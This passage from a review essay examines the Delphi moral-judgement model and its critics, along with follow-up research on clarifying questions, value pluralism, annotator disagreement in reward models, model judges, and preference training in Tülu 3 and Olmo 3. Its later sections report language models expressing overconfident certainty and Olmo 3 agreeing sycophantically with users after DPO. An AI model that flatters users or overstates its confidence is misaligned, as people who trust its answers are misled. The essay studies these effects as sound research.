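Talat and colleagues argue that Delphi's verdicts are normative even if the system is called descriptive. In their view, calling an action wrong means saying that people ought not to do it, so a system that produces moral verdicts creates and reinforces norms. In their 2022 revision, Jiang and colleagues replied by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. They said that moving from "most people think this" to "everyone should accept this" requires a further argument,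 which they don't make.

The reply is sound about the team's intentions, but the comparison with a survey is weak. Survey results identify whose opinions they report, while Delphi's output is "it's wrong", with no mention of American crowdworkers, so the objection still applies to the form of the output. The team conceded that users may mistake such a system for a moral authority. By 2025 they were describing Delphi more carefully, as a system trained to predict the judgments of US participants, although they still called its training data a "moral textbook".

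Talat and colleagues argue that averaging people's opinions does not show what is ethical. The average of a crowd's guesses at an ox's weight can come close to the truth because the ox has a definite weight, but they deny that moral questions work this way. They point to anti-Roma prejudice, which is a majority view in parts of Europe, and to past acceptance of slavery. Societies changed their minds about slavery through dissent and debate, and a model that outputs the prevailing view leaves no room for either. Talat and colleagues also argue that a normative system built from conflicting judgments would contradict itself.

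The team answered the point about contradiction convincingly. Moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, so conflicting intuitions can still lead to a consistent result. But this answer relies on a process that Delphi does not carry out. The team partly acknowledged this when they wrote that Delphi does not resolve inconsistencies in the way those philosophical theories require.

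The team agreed with its critics about majority prejudice and offered Delphi+ and the hybrid as first steps. Delphi+ still relies on crowdworkers' opinions, though about better-chosen cases. The hybrid can overrule a prejudiced verdict, but only if someone has chosen suitable rules, and choosing them brings back the researcher's own values, which the team had hoped to minimize. Neither system provides the public debate that Talat and colleagues consider essential.

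**The annotators were not diverse.** The first version of the Delphi paper claimed that its sources represented diverse moral judgments. Talat and colleagues pointed out that the source datasets drew on a narrow pool of annotators, and that demographic information was missing for the workers the Delphi team hired itself. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues conceded the main point, describing the judgments as coming primarily from "educated, white crowdworkers in the US" and calling for data from a worldwide population. They also report that, as a result, Delphi treats eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive. They did not collect new data to correct this, and they again recorded no demographic details for the workers who rated Delphi's verdicts.

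Talat and colleagues argue that no one is accountable for Delphi's verdicts, because the model combines crowdworkers' judgments into new ones that no particular person holds or has to defend. Crowdworkers can answer for their own judgments, but they have no control over what a model does with them. If a company built such a model into an automated system, the people affected would have little chance to challenge its decisions.

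The team's closest reply is that humans should decide whether and how to use such a system, and that governments should regulate misuse. The team assigns responsibility only in general terms and doesn't say who would answer for a particular verdict, so the objection still stands. It matters more in the uses the team recommends, where Delphi works inside other software. In one experiment, Delphi chose among possible next sentences for a story generator, and readers rated the resulting stories as more caring and fair. In a product, users might never know that such a filter was there.

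Talat and colleagues also made two smaller criticisms. They complained that the paper represented almost only the views of computer scientists. The philosopher Regina Rini joined the team for the 2022 revision, and Sydney Levine, who contributed expertise in moral psychology, joined for the 2025 paper. These additions largely met the complaint. The critics also noted that some verdicts are not moral judgments, such as "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy. The team replied that psychologists have found no clear line between moral norms and social conventions. That justifies including rudeness but not allergies, which are neither a moral matter nor a convention.

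### Asking before judging

Talat and colleagues also objected that Delphi judges brief descriptions without context. *ClarifyDelphi*, led by Valentina Pyatkin with Hwang as second author, took up this problem by generating clarifying questions. Offering someone a cup of coffee is normally kind, but not if the person is a toddler. "Who did you offer it to?" is a more useful question than "When did you offer it?", because its possible answers lead to different verdicts.

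The researchers first trained a model to write questions, using about five crowdsourced questions for each of some 6,400 situations. They then improved it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. For each question, a second model invented one answer that would strengthen the usual judgment and one that would weaken it. The system added each answer to the situation and had Delphi assign probabilities to "bad", "ok" and "good". The reward was

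r = JSD(P_w ‖ P_s),

where P_w and P_s are Delphi's probabilities after the weakening and the strengthening answer. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. A question therefore earned more the further its two answers pulled Delphi's verdicts apart.

Human raters then judged questions for 500 new situations. The main measure was whether they could think of one answer that would support their own verdict and another that would reverse it. ClarifyDelphi scored 0.44, slightly higher than the 0.37 for a system that always asked a "why" question. The question writer without reinforcement learning scored 0.34.

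The reward also depends on Delphi's own probabilities. Another system, which wrote many questions and picked the one with the largest divergence, changed Delphi's verdicts 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi. Yet human raters gave that system only 0.35. The researchers concluded that Delphi's probabilities are an imperfect guide and that relying on them too heavily could pass on Delphi's errors.

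Few researchers have tested this ability since. In *Beyond Verdicts*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one of the papers tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard such as crowdworkers' judgments. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so outside extreme cases there is no correct answer to match. More diverse annotators would not solve this, because different ways of combining their judgments can give different results.

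Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model's verdicts fall within a reasonable range, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether it can give good reasons. They also want tests of whether a model detects that it lacks the information to judge. Only three of the 69 papers tested that, and Snoswell and colleagues name ClarifyDelphi as the clearest example.

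## Plural values, disagreement and doubt in language models

Delphi gives one verdict per question, and its critics objected that averaging people's opinions cannot show what is right. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), with Hwang as third author, tried outputting a list of the considerations for and against an act instead. They drew on value pluralism, the view that several values can be valid at once and can conflict without one correct ranking. Pluralism differs from relativism, which holds that no moral system is more correct than another. A pluralist can think that honesty and kindness both matter and still call torture wrong.

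### Listing what counts for and against an act

The team filtered 1.3 million queries that people had typed into the Delphi demo down to 31,000 situations. For each one, GPT-4 listed relevant values (goods such as freedom or happiness), rights (claims people have against others) and duties (what people owe others). It also explained each entry and labelled it as supporting the act, opposing it or depending on the context. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries with many repeats. Its 97,700 value entries, for example, use only 4,200 different values.

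Sorensen and colleagues then distilled this material into a smaller model, Kaleido, which performs four tasks. They illustrate them with "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings":

- **Generation:** Kaleido names considerations, such as honesty and the friend's well-being.
- **Relevance:** Honesty is relevant here, but economic well-being is not.
- **Valence:** Honesty opposes the lie, and the friend's well-being supports it.
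- **Explanation:** Someone who values honesty may do better to tell the truth, even if it hurts.

The full system generates 100 candidates, then drops those with low relevance scores and those that repeat others. It can also combine the rest into an overall leaning:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a),

where R(v|a) is the relevance of consideration v to act a, and V(v|a) is its valence. Suppose honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and clearly opposes the lie, while the friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.8 and clearly supports it. The total is then 0.9 against and 0.8 in favour. Such an even split suggests that the answer depends on which value a person puts first. A user can also set a value's weight to zero and see how the total changes.

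The team found more even splits for scenarios that other researchers had classed as ambiguous and for controversial judgments in Social Chemistry 101. They also used the totals to predict the judgments in the Commonsense Norm Bank. The totals matched 77.9% of the judgments from ETHICS and 75.4% of those from *Moral Stories*, where always giving the most common label would have scored about 50%. They barely beat that baseline on the other two parts, with 48.2% against 46.7% for Social Chemistry 101 and 64.4% against 63.1% for Social Bias Frames. Fitting the totals to the dataset's labels raised the Social Chemistry 101 score to 63.0%, so part of the shortfall came from how the system turned totals into labels. Delphi, which had been trained on such items, scored higher on all four parts, between 78.0% and 86.5%.

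Crowdworkers compared Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's on 200 situations. The percentages below show how often they preferred Kaleido's, so 50% would be a draw. GPT-4 listed seven items on average.

| Version of Kaleido | Items per list | Preferred overall | Better coverage | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 billion parameters | 8.3 | 58.3% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| 3 billion | 8.2 | 55.5% | 65.1% | 58.9% |
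| 3 billion, longer lists | 11.1 | 58.0% | 86.1% | 69.0% |
| 3 billion, no relevance filter | 11.2 | 51.9% | 81.4% | 64.3% |
| 3 billion, shorter lists | 5.0 | 39.0% | 27.4% | 32.4% |

List length explains part of Kaleido's lead, since the same model clearly lost when it wrote shorter lists. The relevance filter also helped. Unfiltered lists of about 11 items did worse than filtered lists of the same length.

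A more serious worry is that all the values come from GPT-4, which generated every entry in the dataset. Kaleido was also trained to treat a value as relevant to a situation if GPT-4 had listed it for that situation, with values listed for other situations as the irrelevant examples. Its relevance scores correlate only weakly (0.25 to 0.31) with the share of people who find a value relevant.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 might reproduce the values of majority groups and checked for this in several ways. In a sample of a tenth of the data, all three annotators approved 91% of the entries. Annotators suggested a missing consideration only 0.35% of the time. The team also recruited 613 people in the United States from varied backgrounds and found no significant differences between groups in how much they agreed with the entries. They found matches in the data for 97.5% of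 the 41 rights they identified in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

The last check uses an independent list, but it covers only rights. In the other checks, people reacted to what GPT-4 had already written. Someone can agree that respect matters even if their own reasoning started from a religious duty that GPT-4 left out, and a paid crowdworker has little reason to add it. A better test would ask people in several countries to write their own lists before seeing GPT-4's.

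### What happens to a split vote

Chat assistants mostly learn about human preferences in a cruder form. Developers collect preference data, which are records of which of two answers a person or model judged better. They often use these to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

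P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer A and the model trains on all their votes, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Many developers, however, keep only the majority's choice, so A wins every recorded comparison and the fit keeps improving however large the gap grows. In practice the gap stays finite because training stops and the model also has to fit other pairs.

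Using every vote avoids that exaggeration but still loses information about how strong people's preferences are. If 60 of 100 people prefer A and 40 prefer B, the gap is 0.41 whether they all find the answers nearly equal or all have strong preferences.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), again with Hwang as third author, examines how often such splits occur and why. The team obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that had been public only with combined labels. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. After the team set aside pairs on which people had at most slight preferences, annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, annotators had strong preferences on both sides.

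The researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement, often finding more than one per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one answer to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift was 356 words long and the other was 53. Format contributed to 20% and 32% of disputes, an unclear request to 20% and 22%, and mistakes in the answers to 14% and 24%.

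Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement reflects people's different preferences rather than careless annotation. The evidence supports this, although the researchers inferred the reasons for disagreement from the texts and agreed only moderately with each other when labelling those reasons. An assistant could settle many of these disputes by asking how long an answer the user wants, and most are unlike the conflict between honesty and kindness. Disputes over whether it should refuse a request are harder, because one person may prefer an answer that another thinks nobody should get.

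Standard reward models did not capture the disagreement among annotators. One model, trained on averaged HelpSteer2 scores, rated the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart when they strongly disagreed. Training on every individual label instead of the average did not solve the problem.

As an alternative, the team proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, with a mean μ and a variance σ² (here σ is a standard deviation, not the function above). The difference between two answers then follows a normal distribution:

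r(A) − r(B) ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B).

The correlation ρ accounts for annotators rating similar answers alike. A score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, and one larger than 1.5 in either direction counts as a strong preference. The model learns to match the full distribution of annotators' labels.

This can separate the two cases that Bradley-Terry confuses. Suppose 60% of the distribution lies on A's side of zero. If the standard deviation is 0.5, about two-thirds of people would call the answers a tie, but if it is 3, about 40% would strongly prefer A and 23% would strongly prefer B. A normal curve has only one peak, though, so it represents two camps as one wide spread and doesn't show who is in which.

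The new model predicted individual choices about as well as Bradley-Terry models, with roughly 66% accuracy on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. The team also measured how well each model ranked disputed pairs above agreed ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The new model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and a variant that predicts the share of annotators giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Even with these higher scores, the new model would still rank many disputed pairs below agreed ones.

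### Models as judges

Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers. When people disagree about which of two answers is better, these judges favour one as readily as reward models do. On the MultiPref dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that a judge picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed and in 76.0% of those on which they strongly disagreed. When people were divided over a pair in which one answer complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

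Judges also penalised asking for clarification, which *ClarifyDelphi* was built to do. For unclear requests, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for answers that asked the user what they meant. These scores would discourage a developer who trusts such a judge from building an assistant that asks first.

The researchers recommend using their reward model to find disputed prompts and removing them from general benchmarks. They tried this on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts that their model ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge always preferred compliance. Removing such prompts makes the overall ranking fairer, but the benchmark then no longer measures how assistants handle disputed prompts, so developers would need a separate test for that.

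For *Artificial Hivemind*, a study Hwang did not co-author, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human judgments per item, enough to show how opinions were distributed. They compared the ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four judges. All three kinds of system tracked the average human rating less closely when people disagreed. Part of that drop may be statistical, because disputed answers tend to have middling average ratings, and correlations shrink when those averages vary little.

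The same study found that models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Rewarding one of several equally good answers could produce this uniformity, but the study did not establish the cause.

### Doubt that models do not express

Preference data can also affect how certain an assistant sounds. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models from 2023 on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Without special instructions, 5% of answers contained an expression of certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for one, the share rose to 65%, and most models expressed certainty more often than doubt.

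Answers that expressed certainty were wrong less often than answers that expressed doubt, but 47% of them were still wrong, compared with 68% of the doubtful ones. Expressed certainty was therefore a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

The researchers then studied how people respond to such wording. Participants saw obscure questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on the answer about 90% of the time when the opening was confident and about 10% of the time when it was doubtful. They treated openings that expressed no level of confidence, such as "The answer is", much like confident ones, relying on the answer nearly 90% of the time.

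In a longer version, 25 new participants in each group played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether the AI had been right. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When the AI's wording always matched its accuracy, participants decided correctly 97% of the time. For another group, the AI gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. These participants decided correctly 76% of the time while the wording was unreliable and only 86% once it was reliable. People who had started with an underconfident AI recovered to 98%. The groups were small, all the participants were in the United States, and the team excluded the lowest-scoring fifth, so the exact figures are less certain than the difference between the groups.

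Zhou and colleagues traced the overconfidence to training on human feedback. Versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 without that training expressed doubt more often than certainty, and versions with it did the opposite. A public reward model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. In the reward model's preference data, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones.

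The last comparison is weak evidence of a bias against doubt. The difference is small, and if doubtful answers are more often wrong, as they were in the team's tests, annotators may have rejected them for being wrong. The reward model's scores are better evidence because the questions were the same and only the opening words changed, but they come from a single model.

The later paper *Rel-A.I* (2024) found that how competent a model seems also affects how much people rely on it, so wording is only part of the problem. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) calls overconfidence "a consolidated finding", but cites research from 2024 for it. The 47% error rate comes from 2023 models answering one set of questions, so it should not be applied to the much stronger models of 2026.

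### Tülu 3 and the source of its preferences

Hwang also contributed to *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which released Ai2's versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with the data and code for their post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. The paper lists her among 14 people who supported the evaluation tools, removed test questions from the training data and tested competing models, but not among those who prepared the preference data.

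The training had three stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learned to imitate good answers to about 939,000 prompts.
2. **Direct preference optimization (DPO).** It learned from pairs of answers, one marked as chosen and one as rejected.
3. **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.** It earned a reward only when a program could confirm that its answer was correct, as in mathematics, or followed a precise instruction, such as writing exactly three paragraphs.

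DPO needs no separate reward model. In its basic form, it maximises

log σ(β log[π(c)/π₀(c)] − β log[π(r)/π₀(r)]),

where σ is again the Bradley-Terry function, c is the chosen answer and r the rejected one. π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability before this stage, and β is a constant. The formula is Bradley-Terry with the change in the model's own probabilities in place of a score. Lambert and colleagues used a variant that adjusts for the length of the answers.

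GPT-4o supplied most of the preferences. For each prompt, four models wrote answers, and GPT-4o rated them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The team averaged the four ratings, marked the highest-rated answer as chosen and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. No people rated these answers, so the data contain no record of disagreement between people. Averaging the ratings also hides conflicts between values. A very helpful but less honest answer can beat a more honest one, and the training data show only which answer was chosen.

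The team also took prompts from existing preference datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and replaced both the answers and the preference labels with ones from their own pipeline. Models trained on the new versions scored higher on benchmarks. That is a practical reason to use machine labels, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o's judgments were better than people's, because the answers changed too. Most of the benchmarks test skills with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, so a loss of minority preferences would hardly affect the scores.

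At release, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 averaged 76.2 on the team's main benchmarks, compared with 74.1 for Meta's own assistant of that size and 75.3 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its average was 72.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 76.2 after DPO, and the last training stage left it unchanged. The paper says that Tülu 3 beat all open models of similar size on these benchmarks, but its smallest version scored 65.1, below Qwen 2.5 7B's 66.5. On tests the team had set aside during development, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 47.2 and Meta's assistant scored 51.3.

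Ai2's later model family, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), uses the same three stages but gets many of its preference pairs without a judge. A large model writes the chosen answer and a much smaller one writes the rejected answer, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. The contrast between the two answers matters, because training the model only to imitate the chosen answers made it worse. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the chat version used about 260,000 pairs, some of them judged by GPT models.

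Training on these pairs can give a model habits that nobody meant to reward. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model simply agreed with the user. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the final stage. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs led to a lower rate than training only on the pairs from a large and a small model.
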